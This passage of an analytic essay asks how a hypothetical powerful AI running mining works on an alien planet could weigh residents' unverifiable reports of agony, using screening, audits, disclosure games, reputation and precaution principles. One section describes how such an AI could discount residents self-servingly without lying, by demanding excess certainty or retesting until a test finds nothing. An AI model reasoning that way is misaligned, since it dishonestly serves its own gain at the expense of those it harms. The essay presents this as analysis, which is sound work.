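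The AI would also have to consider what it owed the aliens before any of them began to suffer. They could starve themselves to keep their own planet or to make the AI give them a neighbour's. Their hunger would be equally real in both cases, but it wouldn't make the demand for a neighbour's planet fair. An AI that resented the pressure might wrongly think the hunger made their demand to keep their own planet unfair.

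### Rulers who speak for others

Leaders might speak for the residents. Biggs notes that leaders of social movements often exploit them for power or money, so followers look for proof of commitment. During a dispute in 1918, Indian textile workers complained that Gandhi came and went by car and ate well while they went without pay. The next day he gave up food and cars until they got a raise, and the two sides reached a compromise within two days. Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, because someone interested only in private gain wouldn't give up more than leadership was worth to them. But it wouldn't show the AI that the leader's followers were in agony.

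A ruler who shared none of the suffering could have quite different interests:

- **Overstating it.** If the AI paid compensation for each resident in agony, a ruler who took a share would gain by reporting more of them.
- **Denying it.** If the AI paid rent for the site, a ruler who lived far from the works would gain by saying that nobody minded the vibration.
- **Causing it.** If the AI gave 30 baskets of food for each resident in agony and the ruler kept 20, the ruler would gain by moving villages closer to the works.

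Leaders also choose whose suffering to show. Organisers of the 1963 civil rights campaign in Birmingham, Alabama, recruited schoolchildren to fill the jails. Biggs explains that this was partly because children had less to lose from jail than adults, who risked their jobs, but pictures of fire hoses turned on children also made the imbalance of power as stark as possible. If the AI met only children at the edge of the works, it couldn't tell whether they were there because the vibration hurt them most or because someone had chosen them for their effect on it.

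The AI could ask ordinary residents directly, but a powerful enough ruler might have shaped what they want. Bostrom and Shulman warn of engineered consent, where someone designs a mind to accept misery, and of an unusually compliant individual copying itself into a huge exploited underclass. Residents redesigned to accept misery could sincerely say they accept the vibration and still be in agony.

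### An AI with reasons not to believe

The same report could affect an indifferent AI, a self-interested one and a compassionate one differently. Suppose again that an AI loses 24 units by stopping the works. The indifferent AI loses nothing if the residents suffer. The self-interested AI doesn't care about suffering either, but it would lose 50 units to sabotage, which it thinks is 60% likely if the residents are in agony and 20% likely if they aren't. The compassionate AI counts their agony as a loss of 40 units. For simplicity, suppose it ignores the risk of sabotage.

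| Kind of AI | Expected loss from carrying on if the residents are in agony | Expected loss from carrying on if they aren't | Probability of agony above which it stops | How the residents could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | None | They couldn't |
| Self-interested | 30 | 10 | 70% | By seeming determined and dangerous |
| Compassionate | 40 | 0 | 60% | By exaggerating or creating suffering |

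No display would influence the indifferent AI, just as none would have influenced an AI that cared too little in the drought example. Residents who knew the AI was indifferent would save their food and hide their injuries.

A self-interested AI would take aliens' agony seriously only as a sign of trouble, such as sabotage. Aliens with no means of sabotage would gain nothing from the AI even if they proved their agony beyond doubt.

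The compassionate AI would stop for a report that raised the probability of agony to 67%, like the one described earlier. But once residents who felt no agony learned that reports worked, they would all make them too. The AI would then return to its 50% estimate and keep expanding, so its compassion would not help residents who were in agony.

Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) gives a moral and a prudential reason why a powerful AI might treat weaker beings well. The moral reason is that their preferences may matter even if the AI could override them, just as a passenger in a sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open because the others want it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. The prudential reason is that more powerful civilizations might exist elsewhere and treat others according to how they behave. A self-interested AI that believed this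 would have a further reason to stop the works. *What can we say about the cosmic host* replies that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about the motives and rationality of aliens and advanced AI.

An AI that gains from the works also gains from doubting the residents, and it could do so without lying. It could ask for more certainty than it needs. A compassionate AI in this example should stop once it is 60% sure the agony is real. If it demanded 95%, it would be giving the residents' agony only 63% of the weight it claimed to give. It could also keep testing until it got the answer it wanted. Suppose each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing real agony. If the AI carries on whenever at least one test finds nothing, it will carry on in 67% of cases where the agony is real.

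Among people, prior loyalties can defeat seemingly undeniable evidence. Biggs gives the example of a white woman in Selma, Alabama, who wrote to the President in 1965 that Black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches to discredit white Southerners. Observers can also accuse a hunger striker of eating in secret, or decide that someone who burned himself to death was deranged. After British troops shot dead at least four hundred people at a protest in Amritsar in 1919, most of the House of Lords voted in support of the general responsible.

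The listener can also remove the evidence. In Albany, Georgia, the police chief Laurie Pritchett promised to "out-nonviolent" Martin Luther King's campaign and made orderly arrests. When King chose jail over a fine, the mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay it. The protesters won none of their demands, and King concluded that the campaign had failed for lack of open confrontation. Similarly, the AI could replace every harvest that the residents burned. It would seem generous, but the residents would lose their only way to object through sacrifice, and the vibration would continue.

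### Could a stronger AI simply look?

A much stronger AI might not need signals, because it could examine the residents directly. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a similar inspection for private computers, in which a digital mind with full access to the machine would report any crime it found and then discard its memories. Its code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked. They add that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

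Such an inspector could count the residents' digital citizens and expose a false claim that there were a billion of them. It would have more trouble telling whether any were in agony. AI developers can read every number inside the systems they build, yet Bostrom and Shulman say it isn't obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree.

If the residents had living bodies, an inspection might hurt them. The AI might have to open a nervous system to see how it worked, or cause pain to learn what pain looked like there. Truthful residents would have good reason to refuse, because a detailed map of their pain would help anyone who wanted to hurt them. A refusal would therefore be poor evidence that they were lying.

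The AI would also need to know what to look for. Kent suggests that some life may be so unfamiliar in form that most other species wouldn't recognise it as alive. Even if the aliens had a familiar kind of body, the AI would have no known cases of agony to learn from.

A better plan would be to test for lying rather than suffering. The AI could ask volunteers to make true and false statements about things it could check, such as the weather, and record their nervous system activity during each. It could then see whether their activity looked more like lying or telling the truth when they said that the vibration caused them agony. This would give the AI known examples to compare against, which it lacks for pain, and it wouldn't need a theory of consciousness.

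The method might fail if lying on request differs from lying to save one's home, as a posed expression of pain differs from a spontaneous one. It also tests only whether speakers believe what they say. A spokesman misled by his ruler would pass, and so would residents who had altered their nerves on purpose, since the vibration really would cause them agony.

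## How could a negotiation be arranged so that the truth pays?

The AI can give residents a reason to tell the truth by offering help that only residents in agony would want, or by making a false report risky. Each method has a weakness, and several burden truthful residents as well as liars. Residents must also trust the AI, because those who expect it to use their answers against them will say as little as possible.

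### Relief instead of payment

If the AI offered 30 baskets of food to anyone who reported agony, every resident would report it. Suppose it instead offers places in a shelter mounted on springs, which keep the vibration out. Moving in takes time and trouble that a resident values at 8 baskets. Escaping the vibration is worth 50 baskets to a resident in agony and 5 to anyone else, so only residents in agony move in. Economists call this screening, which means designing choices so that people in different states pick different ones.

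*Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives a human example. A government pays $5,000 to anyone who reports an income of $1,000, but some claimants are impostors hiding another $9,000. The poor spend $2,000 a year on cheap housing, and the impostors spend $4,000 on better housing. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with cheap housing, the poor lose nothing, because they would have bought it anyway, but the impostors get housing they don't much want. Nichols and Zeckhauser would go further and offer housing slightly worse than the poor would choose, since this hurts the poor a little and deters impostors more. By the same reasoning, the AI should build plain shelters, because some residents would move into comfortable ones just for the comfort.

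If residents moved into the shelter, that would show that the vibration does something to them that they want to escape, which is about as much as the lame chickens' choice of painkiller showed.

Some residents only want the planet left alone, so an offer to stop the works would attract them as well as residents in pain. The shelter is no use to the first group unless they believe that the AI will stop once enough shelters are full. Then they have a reason to move in together, and moving in no longer shows who is in pain. The AI could promise to treat the shelters only as relief, not as evidence, but then it would carry on digging however many residents moved in. It might do better to change the works, for example by running them at a gentler frequency or stopping at night. Residents in agony would gain a lot from that, while those who only object to the works would still have them on their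 land.

Empty shelters would prove little, because residents might be unable to leave their farms or might not want to sleep in a shelter that the AI had built.

### Ordeals

An ordeal is a burden whose only purpose is to put off people who don't need the help. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, a benefit is worth 100 units to one person and 10 to another, so a burden of 11 units will deter only the second person. The bonfires in the drought were ordeals of this kind.

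Ordeals do the least harm when they burden the needy less than anyone else. An insurer that pays for treatment only in hospital imposes little on the seriously ill, most of whom want to be there, but a good deal on everyone else. Queuing, travelling or arguing a case, however, is probably harder for someone in agony than for anyone else.

*Mental Health and the Targeting of Social Assistance* (Naik, 2025) examines a Dutch welfare reform that added obligations and threatened sanctions. The reform cut the number of people with poor mental health joining the program by 10% relative to those with good mental health. Yet people with poor mental health responded about twice as strongly to changes in the benefit. Naik infers that they needed the money twice as much and that the barriers burdened them 64% more.

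With the same ratios, ordeals would be of little use to the AI. Suppose relief is worth 60 baskets to a resident in agony and 30 to any other resident. If an ordeal were equally hard on everyone, it would separate the two groups as long as it was as bad as losing between 30 and 60 baskets. If it were 64% harder on residents in agony, it would have to be as bad for the others as losing between 30 and about 37 baskets. Residents in agony would then bear the equivalent of losing at least 49 baskets to get relief worth 60.

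The best evidence for ordeals comes from a trial in 400 Indonesian villages. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, compared two ways of choosing families for a cash program. In some villages, officials drew up a list, interviewed families at home and enrolled those who passed a test of their assets. In the others, families had to travel to a site and wait to take the test. The families chosen this way were poorer, consuming 21% less per person, and the very poorest were twice as likely to get the money. Even so, only about 60% of the very poorest applied.

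Making the ordeal harsher by moving the site an average of 1.7 kilometres further away cut applications by 17%, but it deterred rich and poor about equally. Alatas and colleagues estimate that the wait would have to triple, to nine hours or more, before it separated rich from poor noticeably better. Their model suggests that the mild ordeal worked because richer families expected to fail the asset test and so didn't apply. The AI has no such test for agony, so its ordeals would probably work less well.

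Making claimants prove their need repeatedly may be worse than making them prove it once. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* studies an automated system that IBM ran for welfare offices. Checks on new applicants mostly deterred the less needy, while repeat checks on recipients mostly removed the more needy.

### Audits and penalties

The AI could check some reports and punish the false ones. Suppose a liar gains *G* if the lie succeeds and loses *F* if the AI detects it, which happens with probability *p*. On average the lie is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*, so lying doesn't pay if

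*p* > *G*/(*G* + *F*).

If *G* is 10 and *F* is 40, the AI needs to detect only one lie in five. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that Virginia charges toll evaders the toll plus a fee of up to $100. At the full $100 fee, dodging a $5 toll stops paying once the state catches about 5% of evaders.

The rule for dividing help also affects how many audits the AI needs. Suppose it has 60 baskets of food to share between a village that has lost 20 baskets of its harvest and one that has lost 80. If the first village also claims 80, it gets 30 baskets. If the AI divides the food in proportion to claims, an honest claim gets the village only 12 baskets, so it gains 18 by lying. If the AI gives equal amounts but never more than a village claims, an honest claim gets it 20, so it gains 10 by lying. With a penalty of 40 baskets, the AI must detect 31% of lies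 under the proportional rule and 20% under the equal one to make lying unprofitable.

*An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (2026) proves that the equal rule needs the fewest audits when claims can only be high or low and audits are perfect. But the rule gives the village with the larger loss 40 baskets instead of 48.

The AI can also do fewer audits by checking only reports that affect its decision. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) finds that the best rule for a yes-or-no decision adds up weighted reports and checks someone only if their report changes the outcome. Suppose the AI will stop the works if at least six of ten settlements report agony. If exactly six do, it checks them all, but if eight do, it checks none, because no single report changes the decision. A settlement can't gain by lying alone under this rule, but eight settlements that agreed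 to lie would not be checked.

*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that a planner who audits before helping can refuse to help a liar, but one who audits afterwards can't take back what the liar has already enjoyed. If the AI audits first, however, residents in agony have to wait for the result.

Das and colleagues prove that heavier penalties never do harm in their model, where audits never condemn an honest claimant, but real audits make mistakes. Suppose relief is worth 10 to everyone, and a claimant whom the AI condemns loses the relief and incurs a penalty of 40. The table shows how often the AI would have to audit to deter lying, and what an honest claim would then be worth on average.

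| Lies the audit catches | True reports it condemns | Share of claims the AI must audit | Average value of an honest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 10 |
| 85% | 15% | 24% | 8.2 |
| 55% | 45% | 36% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 |

The audit in the third row is about as accurate as the trained observers who tried to spot faked pain. With audits that poor, honest claimants lose most of the value of relief, and those who dislike risk will probably keep quiet. It would help that residents in agony have more to gain from relief than liars do, but an audit no better than a coin toss would still punish both groups equally. Kaplow (2011) analyses the same problem in the law, where the risk of mistaken punishment deters harmless acts as well as harmful ones.

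Something like this seems to happen with US tax credits for low-paid workers. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tax authority refused many claims after audits by mail because people didn't reply or didn't send enough proof. People who had been audited were less likely to claim in later years. In an earlier version of the study, most of this drop was in claims that may already have looked doubtful, so the audits probably deterred some false claims as well as some valid ones.

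An audit could check a lost harvest or a cracked well with reasonable accuracy, but the AI would probably not reach the accuracy in the third row when checking reports of agony.

### When silence counts as an answer

Penalties may be unnecessary if the residents can prove their condition whenever they choose. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't lie about them. The buyer assumes that anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything relevant.

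Suppose the vibration damages an organ, a scan grades the damage from 1 to 5, and the AI gives more relief for worse damage. Residents at 5 will show their scans, because otherwise the AI would treat them as average. The AI can then infer that anyone who shows nothing is at 4 or below, so residents at 4 show theirs, then residents at 3, then those at 2. Only residents at 1 have no reason to show a scan, so the AI assumes that anyone who doesn't show one has the mildest damage.

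People don't reason this far without help. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 people play a similar game with secret numbers from 1 to 5, in which senders earned more when receivers guessed high. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it, which earned them more because receivers guessed too high when they heard nothing. Play reached the predicted outcome only when players swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. An AI might reason better than the receivers did, but it would seldom learn the true state of a resident who had said nothing.

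The argument fails if some residents can't produce proof. Suppose half the residents are in agony, and only 40% of those have access to a scanner that could show it. Then 37.5% of the residents who show nothing are in agony, and an AI that took silence to mean all was well would abandon them all. As far as anyone knows, no scanner can detect agony itself.

Giving proof can also be dangerous. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe two countries close to war over territory. One offers a split without knowing whether the other's army is strong. The other could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point. If the first country thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it makes a low offer, the strong country refuses inspection, and they fight. The residents would likewise expose a weak point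 by proving what hurts them.

Even an AI that had no wish to hurt anyone could exploit the information. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a fully informed party would offer the other just enough to make it accept. If the AI learned that a resident would put up with the vibration for 12 baskets, it could offer only 12, so the resident would rather not reveal that number.

### Dealing more than once

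A resident who expects to need the AI's trust again has a reason to protect it. Suppose a resident gains 10 by lying now but is never trusted again, and being believed is worth 5 in each later exchange. If residents value each exchange at a fraction *D* of the one before, the lost trust is worth 5*D*/(1 − *D*), which is more than the 10 gained by lying if *D* is above two-thirds.

Long gaps between exchanges reduce *D*. If residents discount the future by 1% a year, the truth pays as long as exchanges are no more than 40 years apart, so the listener could be up to 20 light years away. At 5% a year, the limit is seven years between exchanges. An AI beside the works could answer at once, but delays would still matter if decisions were made at a distant star. Residents with short lives might also leave the consequences of lost trust to their descendants.

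Neither the AI nor the residents would know how patient the other was. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2010) examines repeated games of this kind, in which cooperation depends partly on what the players believe about each other. Revealing information slowly may help, because a resident who had already told the AI everything would have nothing left to withhold if the AI broke its word. In the repeated games of *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010), the players' disclosures have to be gradual and open-ended.

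Reputation has two weaknesses here. The residents could tell the truth about small matters for a century and then tell one large lie. If that lie were worth 100 instead of 10, the longest gap at which honesty was the better choice would fall from 40 years to four. Reputation also works only if lies eventually come out. A false report of cracked wells would probably come out in the next drought, but a false report of agony might never come out, so the residents would risk little.

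### Witnesses who can't confer

Separate interviews make some lies harder to sustain, because a group can agree on a story but can't prepare an answer to every question. Wojtowicz and DeDeo compare this with cryptographic protocols in which one party proves that it knows something by answering challenges it couldn't have predicted.

The AI could test this by tossing a coin each night for ten nights to decide whether to run the machines, then asking isolated residents which nights were bad. A resident who felt nothing would have one chance in 1,024 of guessing all ten correctly. The AI would have to keep instruments away, since a resident with a seismometer could also get every night right. Success would show that residents can feel the vibration, though some might feel only a hum.

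The residents might suspect the AI of changing its records to make them look like liars. A cryptographic commitment scheme would prevent this. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) explains that such a scheme lets a sender fix a message without revealing it, then reveal it later and prove that it hasn't changed. The AI could commit to its schedule before the ten nights began. Settlements could also commit to their testimony before hearing anyone else's, which would stop them from copying each other but not from telling a story they had agreed on earlier.

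Neighbours could also testify about one another. People in poor communities presumably know who has recently fallen on hard times, and aid programs often rely on this. *How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2026) tested the idea in Central Java and found little evidence that neighbours' knowledge reflected temporary hardship any better. If the residents were like the people in that study, neighbours would be least useful for judging the new distress the AI asked about.

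### Why should the residents trust the AI?

The AI's promise not to misuse what it learns is cheap talk, just like the residents' report of agony. Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) makes the same point about AI companies, whose statements of ethical commitment can't signal good intentions unless they reliably go with good behaviour. The residents have only seen the AI arrive uninvited and start digging.

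The audit formula applies to the AI as well. If the residents would notice only half of all misuse, the AI would have to lose at least as much when discovered as it would gain by misuse. It could arrange this by giving the residents something valuable to hold, such as control over the power supply to the works. An AI that meant to keep its promise would risk fairly little by doing this, and much less than one that meant to break it.

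DiGiovanni and Clifton study a stronger kind of promise, in which computer programs read one another's code before they act. A program can then disclose its private information only to programs that will disclose theirs and keep to an agreed deal, and punish the rest. In the war example, the strong country would admit inspectors only if the other country's program ruled out attacking the weak point. They prove that such programs can make any efficient outcome stable, provided each party does at least as well as it would if the others punished it.

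Two programs that each wait to see what the other does could wait forever. They can avoid this if each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise does what the other would do in response to it. This leaves each program slightly open to exploitation.

DiGiovanni and Clifton admit that someone who shares code must still show that it governs their behaviour, and that sharing it may give away the secrets at stake. They suggest that copies of each program could inspect one another inside a sealed box, which would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything forbidden. They describe this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor current AI systems meet. The residents aren't programs, so they would also need a machine they trusted to represent them. They would have to understand the AI's code and be sure that no other copy, running different code, controlled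 the digging machines.

The AI could reduce the need for trust by asking for less information. Suppose it lets each settlement choose 40 hours of quiet a week. No settlement can get more by exaggerating, because the total is fixed. Each will choose the hours that help it most. The AI would learn when the residents wanted quiet but not how the vibration hurt them, and it still wouldn't know whether 40 hours was enough.

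### Refusing to pay for created suffering

The AI may also want to promise to give nothing in return for suffering that someone creates as a bargaining tool, though the residents won't like this. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by irrevocably committing to a conditional choice. The promise has to be binding because a compassionate AI would be tempted to give way once the suffering was real, and anyone planning blackmail by self-harm would count on that.

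Suppose the AI meets 100 populations, and 20 of them would create suffering if they knew the AI would give way. With the figures from the hunger-strike example, each of the 20 would add a loss of 34, for a total of 680. Now suppose the AI refuses to give way to populations that create their own suffering. Any population that goes ahead anyway suffers the full loss of 40. The AI will also make mistakes. If it wrongly decides that ten populations in genuine agony brought it on themselves, each loses 40 instead of the 24 it would have lost if the AI had stopped, which adds 160. Refusing still leads to a smaller total loss as long as fewer than 13 of the 20 go ahead.

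This calculation leaves out who bears the loss. The residents who suffer may not have chosen to use suffering as a threat. A ruler might have moved their villages closer to the works, or someone might have created digital minds in order to torment them. These victims have as strong a claim to help as anyone else in agony, and by refusing, the AI would leave them in pain to deter strangers on other planets from making similar threats.

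The AI could avoid some of this by relieving the suffering without granting the demand. It could offer to reverse the change to the residents' nerves, house the villagers somewhere quiet, or rescue the digital minds, while the works continued. This would take away most of the reward for causing suffering, but it wouldn't work if the people responsible could keep the AI away from their victims. The AI would then have to choose between granting the demand and leaving the victims in pain.

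## What should the listener do when a report cannot be verified?

An AI that can't verify a report of suffering doesn't need to be sure the report is true to decide well. It should help when the probability that the report is true, multiplied by the harm that helping would prevent if it is, outweighs the downsides of helping. Where possible, it should begin with steps it can undo, such as pausing the works.

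### Acting on reports that are mostly false

Suppose the AI runs machines near many settlements, and the vibration causes suffering in one in ten of them. The AI loses 2 units by moving its machines away from a settlement, which averts 10 units of harm if the residents are suffering and none if they aren't. Settlements that are suffering complain 90% of the time. The others complain 30% of the time, because they also want the machines gone.

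Out of 100 settlements, 9 complain truthfully and 27 complain falsely, so a complaint raises the probability of suffering from 10% to 25%. Moving the machines prevents 2.5 units of harm on average and causes 2, so the AI should move them even though three in four complaints are false.

Helping is worthwhile whenever the probability of suffering exceeds the burden of helping divided by the harm that help would avert, a threshold of 20% here. This follows signal detection theory, a general method for responding to cases that are hard to tell apart. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* explains that the best decision depends on the evidence, how common each kind of case is, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. An AI that considered only whether most complaints were true would ignore those consequences.

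By the same calculation, the AI should leave silent settlements alone. Only 1 of the 64 that don't complain is suffering. Its residents get no help if the machines stay, but moving the machines away from all 64 would cause a loss of 128 units to avert a loss of 10.

### When complaining pays

If residents learn that complaints get the machines moved, more settlements that aren't suffering will complain. When 40% of these settlements do, the probability that a complaint is true falls to 20%, and the AI does equally well whether it helps or not. The losses in the table include the AI's costs and any suffering it fails to avert.

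| Share of settlements not suffering that complain | Probability that a complaint is true | Loss per 100 settlements if the AI helps none | Loss per 100 settlements if the AI helps all that complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 100 | 82 |
| 40% | 20% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 17% | 100 | 118 |
| 100% | 9% | 100 | 208 |

At 40% the totals are equal, but different parties bear the loss. If the AI helps nobody, the suffering settlements bear all of it. If it helps everyone who complains, it bears 90 units and they bear 10. Someone who thinks the AI should bear the losses its own machines cause would want it to keep helping past this point.

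An AI that judged each complaint separately would stop helping once more than 40% of the settlements that aren't suffering complained, which would set off the same cycle of lying and disbelief as the easily lit bonfires in the drought. Suppose 10% of these settlements would complain even if complaining never brought help, and this share rises steadily to 50% if it always does. The balance point is then 40%, where the AI helps three complainants in four. The total loss at that point is 100, so the AI does no better than if it ignored everyone.

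The AI could do better by deciding its policy in advance. If it committed to helping three in eight complainants, chosen at random, only 25% of the settlements that aren't suffering would complain, and the total loss would fall to about 90. But it would have to turn away settlements it thought worth helping, and it would leave about twice as many suffering as if it helped three in four.

Higher stakes make false complaints matter less. If moving the machines averted 22 units of harm instead of 10, the AI would lose nothing by helping even if every settlement complained. Its situation would then resemble the drought, where the AI did better to send water to everyone when need was common.

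### Monkeys that cry wolf

Animals face a similar choice when they hear an alarm. Tufted capuchins, small South American monkeys, make a "hiccup" call when they see a snake or a wild cat, and others nearby may look around or flee. In *Monkeys crying wolf?*, Wheeler (2009) tested whether capuchins in Argentina also use the call to get food. He put pieces of banana on platforms hung from trees and recorded the calls of selected monkeys in 321 experiments.

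These monkeys gave 60 urgent bouts of hiccups. Another monkey's alarm or aggression prompted 31 of them. Of the other 29, four were reactions to a possible threat, and 25 had no apparent cause except the food. Low-ranking monkeys, which can't win food by force, gave 24 of those 25. At least one neighbour fled in ten cases, and in seven of these the caller probably got more to eat.

About six in seven of the unprompted alarms near the bananas were false, yet other monkeys still sometimes fled when they heard them. Wheeler suggests that the monkeys follow a "better safe than sorry" approach, since fleeing from a false alarm loses a monkey a little food, while ignoring a real predator may get it killed. If dying were a thousand times as bad as losing the food, a monkey would do best to flee whenever more than one alarm in a thousand was true.

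High rates of false signaling can be stable when receivers lose a lot by ignoring a true signal and little by responding to a false one (Wheeler and Hammerschmidt 2012, *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*). This general rule also covers the fox that chases birds with dragging wings. Pied babblers, for example, tolerate drongos, birds that give false alarms to steal their food, because drongos' true alarms improve the babblers' defence against predators, according to *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*.

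Where true signals are worth less, lying can destroy the signaling system. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* models plants that warn one another of attack. A plant can gain by sending a false warning, because its neighbours waste resources defending themselves. But the neighbours then evolve to ignore warnings, so the false warnings don't last.

Capuchins also seem more likely to look around than to flee when alarms are least reliable. Wheeler (2010), in *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts*, recorded how monkeys reacted to alarms that had no visible cause. Away from contested food, they fled after 27% of alarms and only looked around after 25%. Near contested bananas, they fled after 8% and only looked around after 22%. A monkey that fled could lose its place at the food, while one that only looked around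 gave up almost nothing.

The monkeys don't seem to tell false alarms from true ones by their sound. When Wheeler and Hammerschmidt played recordings away from contested food, monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 true ones. They seem to judge a call by the situation in which they hear it. It isn't clear whether they doubt alarms near food, or believe them just as much and decide the food is worth the risk.

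Other animals handle false alarms differently. Siberian jays sometimes give false warnings to get at their neighbours' food. *Who do you trust?* (Cunha and Griesser, 2021) found that breeding jays fled sooner when they heard recorded warnings from former group members than from neighbours or strangers. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that these monkeys responded to alarms more often when competition was high, and found no direct evidence of a defence against deception.

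A capuchin that wrongly ignores an alarm may be eaten, so natural selection favors capuchins that listen. But when the AI wrongly ignores a complaint, the residents bear the loss. An AI that learned only from its own losses could stop listening altogether and never find out it was wrong.

### Demanding proof

The AI could refuse to help until it had proof. This attitude resembles what Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, calls an "incautionary principle", which permits us to treat beings as non-sentient whenever we are unsure. He finds it less plausible than the two alternatives he considers.

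The main reason to demand proof is that a liar could not get help from the AI with words alone. But residents who learned what the AI counted as proof, and could fake it, would get help ahead of honest sufferers who could not produce it. A ruler who wanted the rent from the site could exploit the demand even more easily, because he would only have to keep the AI unsure, which is easier than persuading it that his people felt nothing.

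In the example, an AI that required 95% certainty would never act on a complaint, so none of the ten suffering settlements would get help. Birch begins his book with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who was 26 when inflammation of her brain and spinal cord left her unresponsive for about five months. Her clinicians presumed that she was unconscious, so nobody explained her feeding tube to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightened she had been and how she had tried to hold her breath "to get away from all the pain". *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2025) argues that decision makers have often overlooked serious risks because they were too sure that a being felt nothing.

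### Multiplying probability by harm

One of Sebo's alternatives is an expected value principle, under which we multiply the probability that a being is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. The example of the settlements applies the same idea to suffering. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports that Sebo's 2025 book stays neutral between the expected value principle and a precautionary view that we should assume any harm that might occur will occur.

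A strategic alien could exploit the expected value principle by claiming an enormous harm, as the residents did when they said they felt pain a hundred times as intensely as the AI had assumed. It could also claim that an enormous number of beings might be suffering. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss what Sebo calls "Pascal's bugging", in which a very low chance that microbes are sentient, multiplied by the number of microbes, might outweigh human interests. Residents with computers could create trillions of simple programs and ask the AI to consider each one.

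The listener could reject some of these claims by setting a minimum probability. In *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, Sebo (2024) argues that a being deserves some consideration if the chance that it matters is at least one in a thousand, and leaves open whether one in a million would be enough. If the listener published its cutoff, though, liars would know how much evidence to fake.

This approach fails truthful settlements whose neighbours lie. When half of the settlements that aren't suffering complain, the probability that a complaint is true is only 17%, so the AI turns everyone away, including nine suffering settlements that told the truth.

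### Proportionate precaution

Birch proposes that if the evidence makes a being a sentience candidate, decision makers must consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk of making it suffer, and must reach a decision rather than leave the matter open indefinitely. He suggests that panels of ordinary citizens judge whether each precaution is permissible in principle, reduces the risk to an acceptable level, goes no further than reasonably necessary, and is consistent with how similar cases are treated.

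A panel considering the works might agree to move the machines away from a settlement but refuse to abandon the planet, since moving them would be enough to protect the residents. It could also refuse to treat an extravagant claim of suffering as decisive.

Strategic residents could respond by asking for a little at a time. Suppose that the AI would lose 24 units by halting the works, and a panel would think this disproportionate. Twelve requests for 2 units each would add up to the same loss, but the panel might grant each one. The consistency test could help the residents, because every concession would be a precedent for the next. To prevent this, the panel would have to consider the requests together.

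The results would also depend on who sat on the panel. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that Birch lets committees decide what is proportionate, and that these committees would probably protect established human interests. They calculate that if seats depended on population and on the likelihood and degree of sentience, insects could have about a hundred representatives for every human one. A panel of copies of the AI would probably favour the works. Seats based on population would give the residents a reason to exaggerate their numbers.

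Birch's procedure could fail to protect a species that nobody has studied. A being counts as a sentience candidate only if there is enough evidence to identify what might harm it and to design precautions. The AI might lack such evidence about residents it had met a week earlier. Birch would make some of these beings a priority for investigation, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that they might be just as sentient as the candidates and only less studied.

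It is unclear how far Birch's caution goes beyond maximizing expected value. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that precaution differs from maximizing expected value only if it sometimes recommends giving up more than the expected loss, such as 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. An AI that was cautious in this way might help every settlement that complained, even if only 17% of complaints were true. The nine truthful settlements would get help, but the total loss would rise from 100 to 118.

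Caution alone doesn't tell us which mistake to avoid. Sebo (2022), in *Moral Circle Explosion*, says that treating someone as an object is worse than treating an object as someone, but that the second mistake is still bad because it can lead us to put objects ahead of beings that matter. Zuradzki, in a commentary on Birch's book, asks for a justification that takes more account of the differences between domains. For example, if a plant supplied power to hospitals on another continent, an AI that shut it down as a precaution would risk patients' lives.

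### Is suspicion unfair to honest residents?

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that listeners wrong a speaker when prejudice makes them give the speaker's word less credit than it deserves. She calls this testimonial injustice. One of her main examples is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man falsely accused of rape.

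An AI that was suspicious of every complaint from the residents would seem to wrong the honest ones in a similar way. In the example, it gives a truthful settlement only a 25% chance of telling the truth, because other settlements lie. The truthful residents have done nothing to deserve this, and they can't change it by saying more.

The AI could reply that it is using a statistic and isn't prejudiced. But it has no way to count false complaints of agony, so its estimate of how often residents lie is partly a guess, which prejudice could easily influence. It would help if it guessed 30% but not if it guessed 50%. An AI that guessed too high and stopped investigating would have no reason to correct its estimate.

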